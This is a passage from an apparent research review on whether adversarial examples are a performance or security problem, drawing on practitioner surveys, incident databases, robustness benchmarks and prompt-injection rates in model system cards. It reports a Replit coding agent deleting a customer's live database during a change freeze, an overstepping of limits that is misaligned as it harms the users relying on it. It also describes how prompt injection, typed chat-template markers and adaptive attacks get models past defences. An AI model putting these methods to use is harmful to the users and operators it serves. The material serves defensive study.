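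The exception worked for a defence contractor, where attacks on models were a regular concern. Even there, clients often did not ask for protection, and the team had to convince its data suppliers that the threat was real. No other participant recalled a project that considered such attacks, and nobody had learned about them in company training. Three had taken university courses that covered the subject, but none could describe a defence in concrete terms. Some participants wanted to learn more after the interviewers explained the subject, but one still considered computer science and cybersecurity "completely separate fields".

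Participants judged their models mainly by accuracy and related scores. Some also tried to break them by hand. One invited colleagues to enter anything they liked and promised a treat to whoever made the model fail. Others tested negative numbers, very large numbers or complicated sentences. No participant monitored a model for attacks, although some compared recent data with older data or waited for clients to complain.

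These teams' habits are weak evidence for any of the three views, because most participants had not considered adversarial examples at all. The teams appear to follow the performance view, but Ford and colleagues and others who defend that view want developers to test models on noise and corruptions, and to measure robust accuracy if attackers matter. The participants did little of this apart from occasional tests by hand.

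Some participants classified the problem as a security problem, and this made them less likely to deal with it. One said protecting models was the job of the company's security programmer. Another expected the security team to stop an attack before it reached the models, even though clients could already send inputs to those models and see the results. A third thought an attacker would first have to break into the company's internal systems, although the company had a public interface to its models.

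The security team might have corrected these mistakes, but several participants hardly knew its members. One described the team as "relatively isolated" and had never worked on a project with it. When such a company labels a problem "security", the problem can fall to people who do not work on the model, while those who do consider it someone else's responsibility.

Participants also disagreed about whether to accept lower accuracy in exchange for a defence. One said that customers would accept it if an attack could ruin the project. Another, who worked on financial predictions, said that a bank would not want to lose money through lower accuracy, so the security staff should adapt rather than the modellers. Others had no time or budget for a defence.

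Mink and colleagues interviewed 21 freelancers to find out which obstacles exist, but that sample cannot show how common each one is. They did not interview security staff, who might have had their own complaints about the modellers.

### Does a person's job predict the answer?

No study covered here directly tested whether data scientists see adversarial examples as errors and security analysts see them as vulnerabilities. The partial evidence suggests that job title matters less than one might expect.

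Kumar and colleagues were best placed to compare security analysts with machine learning engineers, because they interviewed both, but they counted answers by organisation rather than by role. The individual remarks they quote do not follow the expected pattern. One security analyst considered attacks on machine learning futuristic. One machine learning engineer took attackers seriously, did not expect any system to be "immune from spoofing", and wanted to manage the threat using confidence levels, expected performance and the worst possible outcome. Because they were used to well-tested software from large companies, many security analysts assumed that popular machine learning libraries were already secure against such attacks.

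In the survey of 139 practitioners, Grosse and colleagues compared technical roles, such as engineers, with non-technical ones, such as auditors and product owners. The two groups gave each attack similar relevance ratings. The paper counts 48 people as technical and 91 as non-technical, but engineers, researchers and data scientists alone made up about 90 of the participants, so the labels may be swapped. That would not change the result. Either way, the comparison does not separate data scientists from security analysts.

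Employer and training seemed to matter more than role. The 15 participants from IT security companies rated evasion 2.73 on average, compared with 1.90 for everyone else. A difference this large would occur by chance about 2% of the time, but this is weak evidence because Grosse and colleagues made the same comparison for six threats. The 40 participants who reported knowledge of adversarial machine learning rated evasion 2.65 on average, compared with 1.73 for the other 99.

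That larger gap may exaggerate the effect of knowledge. The ratings vary more than a four-point scale allows, so the averages seem to count "I don't know" as a very low score. People who knew little about attacks probably gave that answer more often, which would lower their average even if they were just as worried. It is also unclear whether knowledge causes worry, as Grosse and colleagues acknowledge, because people who are already worried have a reason to learn more.

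*Comparative Insights on Adversarial Machine Learning from Industry and Academia* (Kakkad, Chung and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar pattern among 12 professionals. Those with education or work experience in security tended to be more concerned about attacks on machine learning (p = 0.017 and p = 0.035). For education and work experience in machine learning, the p-values were 0.056 and 0.101, which Kakkad and colleagues treat as no correlation. With 12 people, one different answer could move a result across the usual threshold of 0.05, so the survey suggests a link between security training and concern but does not rule out one for machine learning training.

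Experience also varied within a field. Of the four people in cybersecurity whom Bieringer and colleagues interviewed, one designed systems with known attacks on machine learning in mind, while another could not yet imagine how evasion would work in real life.

Kakkad and colleagues also had 15 students, mostly with a background in information security, try two hacking exercises. In one, they fed a bakery's chatbot misleading messages until it confused one product with another. Afterwards, more of them disagreed with the statement that machine learning and security are unrelated. The study had no comparison group, and the students were already enthusiasts. Still, if two 15-minute exercises can change opinions, practitioners' answers probably depend a lot on how a researcher explains the attack. A survey that asked directly whether adversarial examples are a performance problem or a security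 problem would need to describe evasion without calling it an attack or a loss of performance.

### The experts' mixed answer

People who have studied the subject do not necessarily choose one side. At a July 2022 workshop described by Musser and colleagues, several participants compared AI vulnerabilities to algorithmic bias, but the group still favoured handling them through existing security processes.

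These positions are more compatible than they seem, because comparing adversarial examples to bias describes the kind of fault they are, not who should handle it. Bias in a model is a tendency spread over many outputs, and developers usually reduce it gradually because there is no single faulty line of code to replace. Someone can believe that adversarial examples are like this and still want an outsider who finds one to report it to the security team, since that team already receives reports, judges their severity and warns the people affected.

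A questionnaire that offered only "performance" or "security" would not let respondents say that adversarial examples are both. It would be better to ask separately what causes the failure, who should handle it and when it counts as fixed. A discussion among specialists cannot show how many practitioners share their views, but it does show that the choice between two labels is too narrow.

### Most of the answers predate language-model products

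The workshop took place before the release of ChatGPT in November 2022, and so did at least two of the six studies:

| Study | Date | Sample | Coverage of language-model products |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kumar and colleagues | Published 2020 | 28 organisations | Before ChatGPT |
| Bieringer and colleagues | Published August 2022 | 15 practitioners | Before ChatGPT |
| Grosse and colleagues, first survey | Published 2022 | 139 practitioners | Almost certainly before ChatGPT |
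| Mink and colleagues | Published August 2023 | 21 data scientists and engineers | Mostly forecasting and classification |
| Grosse and colleagues, second survey | April to July 2023 | 271 practitioners | Left out people who worked only with tools such as ChatGPT |
| Kakkad and colleagues | Published 2026, with some recruitment at a 2023 conference | 12 professionals and 15 students | A chatbot exercise for the students |

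The professionals in the 2026 paper had mostly worked with older kinds of model, such as decision trees and regression, so the evidence is of very little use for judging how people who build agents classify prompt injection or jailbreaks.

Some of the findings may hold today. Developers who build a chatbot can be as isolated from the security team as those who build a sales forecast, and a company that measured only accuracy in 2022 may still do so.

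Practitioners' reasons for dismissing evasion are probably the most outdated of these findings. In the first survey by Grosse and colleagues, the most common reason was that an attacker could not get at the data the model would receive. This can be true of a hospital's internal forecasts, but an assistant that reads email takes input from anyone who knows the address. A security analyst told Kumar and colleagues that phishing was the main threat and that attacks on models were futuristic, but a single email may now combine the two.

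## What recorded incidents and flaws show

Most of the practitioners in those surveys worried more about leaked data and weak access control than about attacks on models. Records of what has gone wrong mostly show the same pattern, but they count different things. Some list incidents in which someone was harmed, others list flaws that a developer or researcher found before anyone was harmed, and several mix the two.

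### Neglected security practice

Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues (2024), in *When Your AI Becomes a Target*, built a database of 32 AI security incidents, some from earlier reports and some they gathered themselves. Many of the incidents came from ignoring established security and privacy practices. Grosse and colleagues thought access control might help against direct attacks on the AI, but they found little research on best practice.

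"Many" is a weaker claim than "most", and the 32 incidents were not a random sample of all incidents. Grosse and colleagues also complain that published reports leave out crucial facts about the company and its application, which makes it hard to study the attackers' motives. Without knowing the motive, a reader may be unable to tell whether anyone fooled a model on purpose.

*Top 5 AI System Breaches for 2025 to date & Lessons learnt* (2025), a list on a personal blog, describes a breach at Paradox.ai, a supplier to McDonald's, in which a trivial password gave full access to the system. A company with no AI could have had the same breach, but the list files it under two categories of language-model risk, "Sensitive Data Exposure" and "Insecure Plugin Design". If other people who collect incidents do the same, some of the flaws they count as AI flaws are conventional ones.

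One survey found a more even split between software vulnerabilities and AI model flaws. Security Boulevard's *Survey Surfaces Rising Number of AI Security Incidents* (2025) describes a survey of 1,025 IT and security professionals by Tenable, a security company, and the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry group. About a third (34%) reported an AI-related breach. The most common causes were exploited software vulnerabilities (21%), AI model flaws (19%) and insiders (18%). At most 349 people reported a breach, so the two-point gap between software vulnerabilities and model flaws is well within sampling error. Respondents may also have counted anything from a prompt injection to an invented answer as a "model flaw".

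### What developers report

Nguyen, Le and Babar (2026) had far more material for *Securing the AI Supply Chain*. They collected discussions from Hugging Face, where developers share models, and GitHub, where they share code, then used keywords and a trained classifier to pick out 312,868 posts about security. They read a sample of 753 and labelled the problems and proposed remedies by hand. A post could receive several labels. They found 32 types of issue and 24 types of solution in four themes.

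| Theme | Issue labels | Share of issue labels | Solution labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| System and software | 945 | 62% | 369 |
| External tools and ecosystem | 339 | 22% | 289 |
| Model | 164 | 11% | 33 |
| Data | 77 | 5% | 6 |

Models and data together accounted for 241 of the 1,525 issue labels, or about 16%. The largest groups in the software theme were incompatible files, frameworks and packages (325), code execution (229), deployment and infrastructure (182), and memory and resources (162). Another 201 labels concerned the security of third-party packages.

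Unsafe deserialisation, in which loading a file runs code hidden inside it, accounted for 85 of the code execution labels. Python's pickle format, which some developers use to store models, allows this. Someone who downloads a malicious model in that format can lose control of their computer before the model classifies anything. In another discussion, a developer warned that users of ComfyUI, an image generation tool, had exposed more than 1,000 copies to the public internet by using a setting they did not understand. An attacker can exploit these conventional flaws in AI products without knowing how any model learned.

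The 16% share for models and data could be too low or too high. Nguyen and colleagues count accidents as security issues if they undermine confidentiality, integrity or availability, so a crash caused by two incompatible packages qualifies. Without the 325 labels for incompatibility, the share rises to 20%. But about half of the sampled posts came from Hugging Face, which supplied fewer than 3% of all security posts. People probably discuss models more on a site for sharing models, in which case the combined sample overstates their share.

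Adversarial examples make up an even smaller share. The group of labels for model inputs, which includes prompt injection and manipulated images, has 63, or about 4%. Most of the labels in the model theme concern outputs, such as generated code with known security holes.

Nguyen and colleagues also put some attacks on models under other themes. One discussion described how misspelled prompts got past a detector for prompt injection. This is an evasion attack on a classifier, like the spammers' tricks, but they put it under external tools because the detector was a security product. In an image-scaling attack, an image shows something different once software shrinks it to the size the model accepts. They counted this issue under models, even though developers proposed fixing it with ordinary input checks in the software.

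Models and data account for 16% of the issue labels but less than 6% of the solution labels. Nguyen and colleagues conclude that developers treat models as black boxes and work around their flaws. This could also help explain the low issue count, since people have less reason to report a problem they do not expect anyone to fix.

### Would a robust model have helped?

Raff and colleagues reviewed eight cases that others had presented as real-world or practical attacks on machine learning, most of them from a list kept by MITRE, a US research organisation. In three of the cases, the model and the conventional defences failed to very different degrees.

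The antivirus product Cylance combined a machine learning detector with a list of trusted software to prevent false alarms. Without breaking into the company, an outside party worked out the list from the product and copied text associated with trusted programs into malicious files. Cylance then classified the files as harmless. Raff and colleagues describe the attack as a rediscovery of the good-word attack on spam filters. The remedy reportedly included robust machine learning, which they considered one of the few workable defences in this case.

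A simple scoring rule shows how such a remedy can work. Suppose a detector blocks any file that scores 0 or more, a malicious file scores 3, and each trusted piece of text lowers the score by 0.5. Seven pieces are enough to get the file through. If the developers restrict the detector so that nothing in a file can lower its score, adding text no longer helps the attacker. Raff and colleagues cite research on detectors of this kind. However, such a detector can't use evidence that a file is harmless, which may bring back the false alarms that the list was meant to prevent.

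A spam filter sold by Proofpoint added metadata to emails, and outsiders could read it. They used this metadata to train a copy of the filter's model, wrote emails that fooled the copy, and found that the same emails fooled the original. Exposing the metadata was a conventional flaw, but the attack also depended on the model misclassifying those emails. Removing the metadata would have made the model harder to copy without changing how it classified emails.

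Raff and colleagues think Proofpoint needed no particular remedy, because the attack left several other parts of the filter untouched and the product as a whole still worked. But those parts would not necessarily have stopped the emails just because nobody attacked them. A robust model might have helped, and how much depends on what the rest of the filter would have caught.

In the face-recognition case, the operator had misconfigured a web service, so anyone could obtain the system's training data and code. The model had not failed, and a robust one would not have prevented the leak. Robustness would have helped afterwards, because a thief with the data and code could have prepared white-box attacks. Raff and colleagues suggest keeping the original data disconnected from the internet and having the service return only "match" or "no match".

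All three cases came to light because outsiders found and reported a weakness, not because criminals had used it. Only one of the eight cases involved a known theft carried out by fooling a model. In that case, fraudsters in China used stolen photographs and deepfakes to pass a government tax office's face-recognition check, and obtained $77 million through false invoices. This was an evasion attack under a broad definition, because they crafted inputs to make a model give the wrong answer. But resistance to small pixel changes would have done little to stop a convincing video of somebody else's face. Raff and colleagues recommend fingerprints, or registration in person followed by a cryptographic key.

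### Prompt injection and the software around it

Prompt injection cases are harder to divide between model and software, because both usually have to fail. In June 2025 researchers at Aim Security reported a leak in Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant that works with a company's emails and documents. *Top 5 AI System Breaches for 2025 to date & Lessons learnt* classes it as an indirect prompt injection and as "zero-click", meaning the victim did not have to click anything. *Beyond Predictable Paths* (Pustozerova, Bagdasarian and colleagues, 2026) lists it as EchoLeak, along with flaws in Copilot Studio and GitHub Copilot. All of these have CVE numbers.

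An attack of this kind works only if the model follows instructions in an outsider's text, the assistant has access to confidential data while it reads that text, and the surrounding software lets that data be sent out. Developers can restrict access and outgoing data without changing the model. If the assistant cannot send anything outside the company, the outsider receives nothing even if the model follows the instructions.

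Another flaw, from the posts that Nguyen and colleagues studied, shows more clearly where the conventional part ends. A chat model receives the developer's instructions and the user's message as one sequence of tokens (the units of text a model processes), with special markers showing where each begins. If a user types one of these markers, the software may convert it into a real marker. The model then receives what looks like new developer instructions. Developers suggested adding the real markers only after the software has converted the user's text into tokens, so that a typed marker remains ordinary text.

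Like the fix for SQL injection, this one completely fixes a conventional flaw if developers implement it correctly. It does not stop the model from following a plainly worded request in the user's text or in a document, which is a weakness in the model itself.

Prompt injection accounts for a large share of recorded agent incidents but very few of those that did harm. *Replication of Agentic Security Events* (Wang, Alam and colleagues, 2026) collected 253 reports about agents from January 2025 to October 2026 and kept the 199 that met its criteria. Of these, 82 (41%) stemmed from untrusted instructions, but 89 of the 199 were demonstrations by researchers. Of the 72 incidents that caused real-world harm, 62 had no attacker and only two were prompt injections.

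One of the accidents happened in July 2025, when a coding agent from the company Replit deleted a customer's live database during a period in which it was supposed to change nothing. The report blamed a database that the agent's development work shared with the live site. Wang and colleagues rebuilt this incident and 95 others offline. They also made a copy of each that lacked only the cause named in the report, and measured the cause's effect as

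harm rate with the cause present − harm rate with it removed.

In the Replit test, current models deleted live data in about half of the runs. When the agent's tests used a temporary database, the data survived all 15 runs. Across all the rebuilt incidents, five current models repeated the reported mistake in 18% to 33% of runs, but they did so in at most 1% of runs when the blamed cause was absent.

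These results support the view that the environment matters most, but the model's behaviour was also a cause. When Wang and colleagues added a warning that named the danger and its consequence, all five models did less harm, and the rate for Claude Sonnet 4.6 fell to 2%. With a note of the same length that did not mention the danger, the rates stayed between 83% and 98%. Changing the environment or better informing the model can therefore prevent this kind of accident.

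Anyone who sorts such incidents by cause has to choose which cause to record when a report names several. Wang and colleagues recorded the one closest to the agent's decision, so they counted the deletion of a wrong database as the agent picking the wrong target. Someone who instead recorded the first safeguard to fail would count more conventional flaws in the same reports.

### What the records leave out

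Incident records probably undercount evasion attacks. A deleted database is obvious to whoever finds it, but a successful evasion attack usually leaves behind a normal result, such as a file marked harmless or a payment marked legitimate. Investigators may later notice a theft without ever learning that a crafted input fooled the classifier.

Companies also have little reason to publicise attacks that worked. As of July 2026, Bieringer and colleagues compared nine collections of AI incidents and flaws, which ranged from 31 to more than 16,600 entries. Most rely on public media articles rather than reports from the organisations affected. Only Grosse and colleagues' collection of 32 incidents has anonymous reports. *From Incidents to Insights* (2025) likewise finds that the two most prominent AI incident databases draw mainly on news and trade media, which can only cover events that become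 public.

Even public reports may be hard to use. *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features* started with 1,130 incidents from one of those databases and ended with 320 that could be linked to the AI vendors in the study. Wang and colleagues had to correct 76 of their 253 records, usually a number, a date or the name of a model. In one case, the headline was that an AI agent had deleted a finished season of a Swedish television show, but the broadcaster investigated and found human error.

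A collection of incidents that includes researchers' demonstrations can make prompt injection look more common than it is among real attacks. Researchers look for prompt injections because they are new, and they publish the ones they find, but few would write a paper about another weak password.

How much under-reporting would it take to change the ranking? If evasion makes up a share s of the records, and other problems are k times as likely to be recorded, its true share is

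ks / (ks + 1 − s).

In the developer study, problems with model inputs made up 4% of the issue labels. If developers are ten times as likely to report other problems, the true share is about 30%. Model inputs would account for half of all problems only if developers were about 23 times as likely to report the others. Conventional flaws in that study would therefore still be more common even if problems with model inputs were substantially under-reported. The difference in reporting rates could be much larger for incidents, because a company may never notice a successful evasion. Nobody has measured that difference.

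### What frequency can and cannot settle

If conventional flaws are more common and easier to fix, most companies should deal with them first. Suppose that a company expects 20 equally harmful incidents, 16 from conventional flaws and four from attacks on its model. For the same money, it can prevent three-quarters of the conventional incidents or a quarter of the attacks on the model. The first choice prevents 12 incidents and the second prevents one. An attack on the model would have to do 12 times as much harm as a conventional incident before the second choice was equally good. (The figures are invented.)

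The size of the possible harm can therefore change what organisations spend on first. Pustozerova and colleagues report that attackers overwhelmingly prefer cheaper and more reliable methods, such as phishing, stolen credentials and tampering with suppliers' software, but still want organisations to prepare for attacks on agents because these could do great damage.

On the security view, a failure matters if an attacker could exploit it at will, even if no criminal has done so yet, so none of this shows that adversarial examples are a performance problem. Phishing is far more common than attacks on encryption, but people still treat a broken cipher as a security problem. In the Cylance case, an attacker could add text to a malicious file that the product had classified correctly and make it get the file wrong. This case shows that a deployed product can have such a weakness, but not how many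 products do. The Proofpoint flaw is on the CVE list, although Raff and colleagues saw no need for a remedy.

A low count of recorded attacks may also mean only that other kinds of attack are cheaper. Suppose a fraudster can rob a bank's customers either by spending $100 on stolen passwords or by spending $500 to craft transactions that fool the bank's fraud detector. If both methods bring in the same amount, a rational fraudster always buys passwords, and the bank records no attacks on its detector. If the bank then improves its login system so that getting in with a stolen password costs $1,000, the fraudster switches to fooling the detector, and every recorded theft is now an evasion attack. The detector is no easier to fool than before, so the earlier record showed only that fooling it cost more than $100.

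For the same reason, a rise in incidents would not prove the security view right. If reports of evasion rose sharply next year, companies would learn that attackers had become more active, but a defender of the performance view could still call each failure a model error and raise the estimated share of attacks in the error budget. To decide between the two views, investigators would need to know whether the attacker could repeat the failure at will and whether correcting it also stopped close variants. Incident reports that leave out basic facts about the application are unlikely to include this information.

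The accidents that Wang and colleagues collected support the performance view in a different way. Of 72 harmful incidents, 62 had no attacker, so a company that runs agents has good reason to work on ordinary mistakes first. But nobody crafted the inputs in those 62 incidents, so they were not adversarial examples. They show a separate problem with agents, which has so far done more recorded harm than attacks have.

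Which defenses to fund first is least certain for agents that read messages from strangers. In the bank example, the fraudster ignored the model because stealing passwords was cheaper. Against an agent with access to a mailbox, a prompt injection may cost no more than a phishing email, and the victim does not have to click on anything. The small number of harmful cases recorded so far could mean that such attacks often fail, that criminals have not yet found a reliable way to profit from them, or that victims have not noticed.

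## Whether models become harder to fool as they improve

Few prompt injections have caused harm, possibly because most attempts now fail. Developers and outside testers have measured how often attempts succeed, and their results also bear on whether adversarial examples are a performance problem or a security problem. Better models and more data should make adversarial examples rarer if they are ordinary errors, while defences should keep failing once attackers adapt if they are a security problem. Both predictions can be correct, since a model may resist most attacks but still fail against someone who keeps changing them.

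### Training against the worst case

Most robust image classifiers come from adversarial training, which changes what the training algorithm tries to minimise. In ordinary training, it looks for weights θ that make the average loss small, where the loss L is a number that grows as the answer gets worse. In adversarial training, it minimises the average of the worst loss an attacker could cause within the limit:

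min over θ of E[ max over ‖d‖ ≤ ε of L(f(x + d; θ), y) ].

In the inner part, the attacker looks for the change d to a given input that does the most harm. The developer's problem is the outer part, finding weights for which even that change does little harm.

The inner problem has an exact solution for the linear classifier in the worked example. With a limit of 0.05 per feature, the worst change always lowers the score by 2.5. The average feature adds 0.002 to the score of 2, while the attacker's change removes 0.0025. Adversarial training would therefore shift weight to features that contribute more than an attacker can remove. This is how it discourages reliance on the fragile patterns that Ilyas and colleagues described.

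To make a deep network harder to fool, developers run an attack on every training image and update the weights on the results. Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, used the common settings for the CIFAR-10 image dataset. Their attack takes ten steps. Each step moves a pixel value by two brightness levels, and the total change to a pixel value can't exceed eight levels. They calculate that a training step with this attack takes nine times as much computation as an ordinary one.

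### Image classifiers since 2018

RobustBench, a public leaderboard, scores defended image classifiers with AutoAttack, a standard set of four attacks. Bunzel (2026), in *VanillaBench*, compared its 186 models with ordinary ones. These are the most robust models in each category, with clean accuracy meaning accuracy on unaltered images:

| Dataset and limit on the change | Robust accuracy | Clean accuracy | Clean accuracy of the best ordinary model |
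|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 8 brightness levels per pixel value | 75.28% | 93.60% | 99.50% |
| CIFAR-10, Euclidean length 0.5 | 87.28% | 95.51% | 99.50% |
| CIFAR-100 (100 classes), 8 levels | 44.78% | 75.13% | 96.08% |
| ImageNet, 4 levels | 62.12% | 78.80% | 91.00% |

The second row can be roughly compared with a 2019 result from Ilyas and colleagues, whose adversarially trained network had a robust accuracy of 70.90% at the same limit and a clean accuracy of 90.83%. The tests were not identical, but both figures have since risen a good deal, with errors under attack falling from about 29% to 13%, as the performance view would predict.

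For the eight-level limit, *Auto-ART* (2026) lists a 2020 model at 43.21% and a 2023 model at 70.69%. The 2020 model was a baseline, so the gap exaggerates progress. Bartoldson and colleagues reached 74% in 2024, and the current leader came later that year. As of July 2026, the leaderboard had no newer model.

The clean accuracy of defended models has risen more slowly. For the eight-level limit on CIFAR-10, Bunzel reports an average of 87.14% for models published in 2018 and 91.42% for those from 2024. Part of the remaining gap between defended and ordinary models is because defended models often use older designs. Bunzel found that defended models scored an average of 7.9 points lower on CIFAR-10 than ordinary models of the same design, and 12 points lower than the best ordinary model. Whether a company should accept such a loss depends on how often it is attacked and what the attacks cost,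 as in Raff and colleagues' break-even calculation.

To reach 74%, Bartoldson and colleagues trained on 300 million synthetic images and used more than 10^21 arithmetic operations, a large amount for a classifier that sorts tiny photographs into ten kinds. By their estimate, training the smallest of Meta's original Llama language models took about 4 × 10^22 operations, so the classifier needed at least a fortieth as much computation as a general language model.

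They also trained many smaller models to predict what further spending would buy. They fitted the loss with a formula of the form

L = A / N^α + B / D^β + E,

where N is the number of weights, D is the number of training images, and the other letters are constants. A bigger model shrinks the first term and more data shrinks the second, but neither affects E. From this floor on the loss, they predict that robust accuracy will level off near 90%. Matching human performance with current methods would take about 10^30 operations, roughly a billion times as many as their best model used.

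In a small test, people also scored only about 90% on the attacked images. About one image in ten had changed so much that its original label no longer fitted. The standard definition assumes that a change within the limit leaves the right answer the same, which was false for those images. Some of the errors on the benchmark therefore come from labels that are no longer correct, and the leading model is about 15 points below a realistic ceiling of 90%, rather than 25 points below 100%.

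All these scores also depend on the attack that produced them. In *Evaluating the Evaluators*, Cinà, Pintor and colleagues (2025) compared versions of the same attack from different software libraries and rated each by how close it came to the best result any attack achieved. One version reached 90.9% and another 26%. A team that used the second would have unknowingly reported a robust accuracy that was too high.

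### Proofs instead of tests

Certified robustness does not depend on which attack is used, because a certificate is a proof that no change to the input within a stated radius alters the model's output.

One way to obtain a certificate is to follow the whole range of possible inputs through the model. In the worked example, changes of up to 0.03 per feature can move the score by at most 1.5. A score of 2 then stays between 0.5 and 3.5, so the answer is certain to remain "yes". With changes of up to 0.05, the range runs from −0.5 to 4.5, so there is no certificate. In a deep network, the ranges have to be followed through every layer, which takes a lot of time and memory and limits how the network can be designed.

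Randomised smoothing works with almost any model. The operator makes many copies of the input, adds Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to each, and lets the model label them all. The most common label becomes the answer. If a is a cautious low estimate of that label's share of the votes, and b a cautious high estimate of the runner-up's share, the certified radius is

r = (σ / 2) × (Φ⁻¹(a) − Φ⁻¹(b)).

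With σ = 0.1, a = 99% and b = 1%, the radius is 0.23. Ford and colleagues' formula gave the same number for a classifier that gets 1% of noisy copies wrong, but as an estimate of the distance to the closest error. For the smoothed classifier, it is a guarantee that the answer stays the same within that distance, which holds with high probability because the shares come from a sample. Developers can therefore use accuracy in noise, which they should improve anyway on the performance view, to protect against an attacker.

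Cullen, Montague and colleagues (2025) argue in *Position* that certified robustness does not yet imply security. A certificate establishes that nearby inputs get the same answer, but not that the answer is right. They give the example of a classifier that always returns the same label with the same confidence, which can be certified for every input but is useless. An image that an attacker has already altered can also be certified, so the operator cannot use a certificate to determine whether an incoming image is genuine.

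Cullen and colleagues add that an attacker who can see the certificates learns where not to search. Certificates also cover only the kind of change they were calculated for, so a certificate for small pixel changes usually doesn't cover rotating the picture. The researchers worry that operators who hear the word "guarantee" will drop other precautions.

The objection is strongest when a deployed model certifies an input whose correct label is unknown. On a labelled test set, developers can count the images that are both correctly classified and certified. Their share of the test set is a lower bound on robust accuracy, whereas testing with a particular attack gives only an upper bound. The lower bound is useful if real attackers keep their changes within the certified limit. Jailbreaks and prompt injections usually have no original input from which to measure a radius, so most evidence on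 language models still comes from attacking the models.

### Published defences under adaptive attack

In October 2025 Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025), in *The Attacker Moves Second*, tested 12 published defences against jailbreaks and prompt injection. Most of the original papers had reported attack success rates near zero. With attacks adapted to each defence, the rate rose above 90% for most of them:

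| Type of defence | Number tested | Success of adaptive attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Extra instructions to the model | 3 | Above 95% for all three |
| Training on known attacks | 3 | 96% for one, every case for the other two |
| A separate detector | 4 | Above 90% for three, 71% for the fourth |
| A secret check unknown to the attacker | 2 | 95% for one, every case for the other |

The attack success rate against one of the trained models rose from a reported 2% to 96%. The original figure was accurate for a fixed set of attacks, but it gave almost no information about other attacks.

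The 95% in the last row is the success rate for an attacker who knew the defence in full. Without that knowledge, the same kind of attack still succeeded 76% of the time. Keeping the defence secret therefore helped somewhat, as Apruzzese and colleagues would expect, but much too little to rely on.

Nasr and colleagues gave their attackers large amounts of computing power to test whether a defence could be broken, not how much computing power that would take. Many real attackers have less. The success rates also come from different benchmarks, so they can't be used to rank the defences. Nasr and colleagues still consider detectors useful for stopping unsophisticated attackers.

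They explain the failed training defences by comparison with image classifiers. There, training on a fixed collection of attacks does not generalise, but training against attacks that the developer keeps optimising has given meaningful protection, at least against the kinds of attack used in training. The failed defences never really solved the inner part of the min-max problem.

OpenAI now trains its language models in the second way, according to Help Net Security's *GPT-Red beat human red teamers on a prompt injection test* (2026). An attacking model called GPT-Red trains alongside a defending model. GPT-Red is rewarded for making the defender fail, and the defender for resisting and finishing its task. GPT-Red succeeded in 84% of scenarios against the older GPT-5.1. GPT-5.6 Sol, trained partly on GPT-Red's attacks, fails on 0.05% of its direct prompt injections, which the attacker enters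 straight into the conversation. Unlike image classifiers, which lose accuracy when trained to resist attacks, the language models showed no loss of capability in OpenAI's tests and no increase in unnecessary refusals.

These are OpenAI's own figures, and the 0.05% comes from the same attacker that helped train the model. Gilmer and colleagues' advice to reserve some types of alteration for testing also applies here.

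### Prompt injection rates in system cards

A system card is the report on capabilities and safety that a developer publishes with a model. In July 2026 Anthropic's card for Claude Opus 5 compared models on indirect prompt injection, in which the attacker hides instructions in material that an agent reads. Schneier on Security's *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (2026) quotes the results:

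| Model | Developer | Attacker succeeds within 15 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | Anthropic | 2.0% |
| Claude Mythos 5 | Anthropic | 2.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Anthropic | 5.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | Anthropic | 5.9% |
| Muse Spark | Meta | 16.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | OpenAI | 20.0% |
| GPT-5.5 | OpenAI | 20.8% |

Anthropic published the comparison, and its own models take the top four places. But the Japanese site TechFeed reports that Anthropic developed the benchmark with the security company Gray Swan and two government bodies, the UK AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation. The benchmark contains 1,130 attacks in 28 scenarios and replaced an older one on which Claude models had come close to the best possible score. Anthropic has since called Mythos 5.1 its most robust model yet on the new benchmark.

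The 20.0% for GPT-5.6 Sol is the success rate when an attacker gets 15 chances to hide instructions in outside material, while OpenAI's 0.05% covers single direct attempts by GPT-Red. OpenAI also reports more than 97% accuracy on several tests of indirect injection. That is compatible with the 20.0%, because an attack that works 1.5% of the time has about a 20% chance of succeeding at least once in 15 independent attempts.

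The number of attempts can change the picture completely. On Gray Swan's older benchmark, a single strong attack got past Claude Opus 4.5 4.7% of the time, as reported in The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*. Ten attempts raised this to 33.6% and a hundred to 63%. Independent attempts would have reached 99% by the hundredth, so retries overlap a great deal in practice. They still turned a rate that sounds tolerable into one that does not. (The two benchmarks differ, so the fall from Opus 4.5 to Opus 5 is not a measured trend.)

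An agent's vulnerability also depends on where it works. VentureBeat reports that Claude Opus 4.6 resisted all 200 attack attempts in a restricted coding environment. When it operated a computer through a graphical interface, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time, and the success rate rose to 78.6% with 200 attempts. Additional safeguards lowered the 200-attempt rate to 57.1%.

Anthropic reports no successful attacks on browser agents based on Opus 5 in 129 test scenarios, according to The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*. The result is remarkable, but it is still compatible with failure in about 2% of similar scenarios, and it is little evidence about attacks that nobody has thought of yet.

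Gray Swan has since published attack success rates from testing that it says it funds independently. iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* reports that Google's Gemini 4 Argon did best, with attackers compromising it 2.3% of the time within 15 attacks, and that Anthropic's models were close behind. At the other end of the range, attackers compromised Nvidia's Nemotron 3.5 Super VL 94.3% of the time. Fakti.bg's *Some AI Models Lie to Achieve Higher Scores* gives a rate of 64.7% for Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro. These models are also recent, so language models in general have not become robust over time.

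### Larger models and longer reasoning

Developers rarely publish the size of their commercial models, so the best evidence comes from comparing models within a family. Opus 5 resists injection better than the smaller Sonnet 5, and Schneier on Security notes that Sol, the most capable version of GPT-5.6, is more robust than the others. Within a family, the stronger model seems to be harder to fool. This pattern does not hold across families, since GPT-5.6 Sol failed ten times as often as Opus 5. Sol also barely improved on its predecessor.

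Cisco's tests of jailbreaks point the same way. Its researchers tried to get 15 commercial models to break their rules, first with single messages and then in longer conversations where they could adapt. SC Media's *Cisco study finds major frontier models susceptible to multi-turn prompt injection attacks* gives these success rates:

| Model | Single message | Longer conversation |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 2.7% | 24.7% |
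| Claude Opus 4.6 | 3.6% | 16.2% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 18.1% | 73.3% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast, reasoning off | 34.1% | 88.3% |
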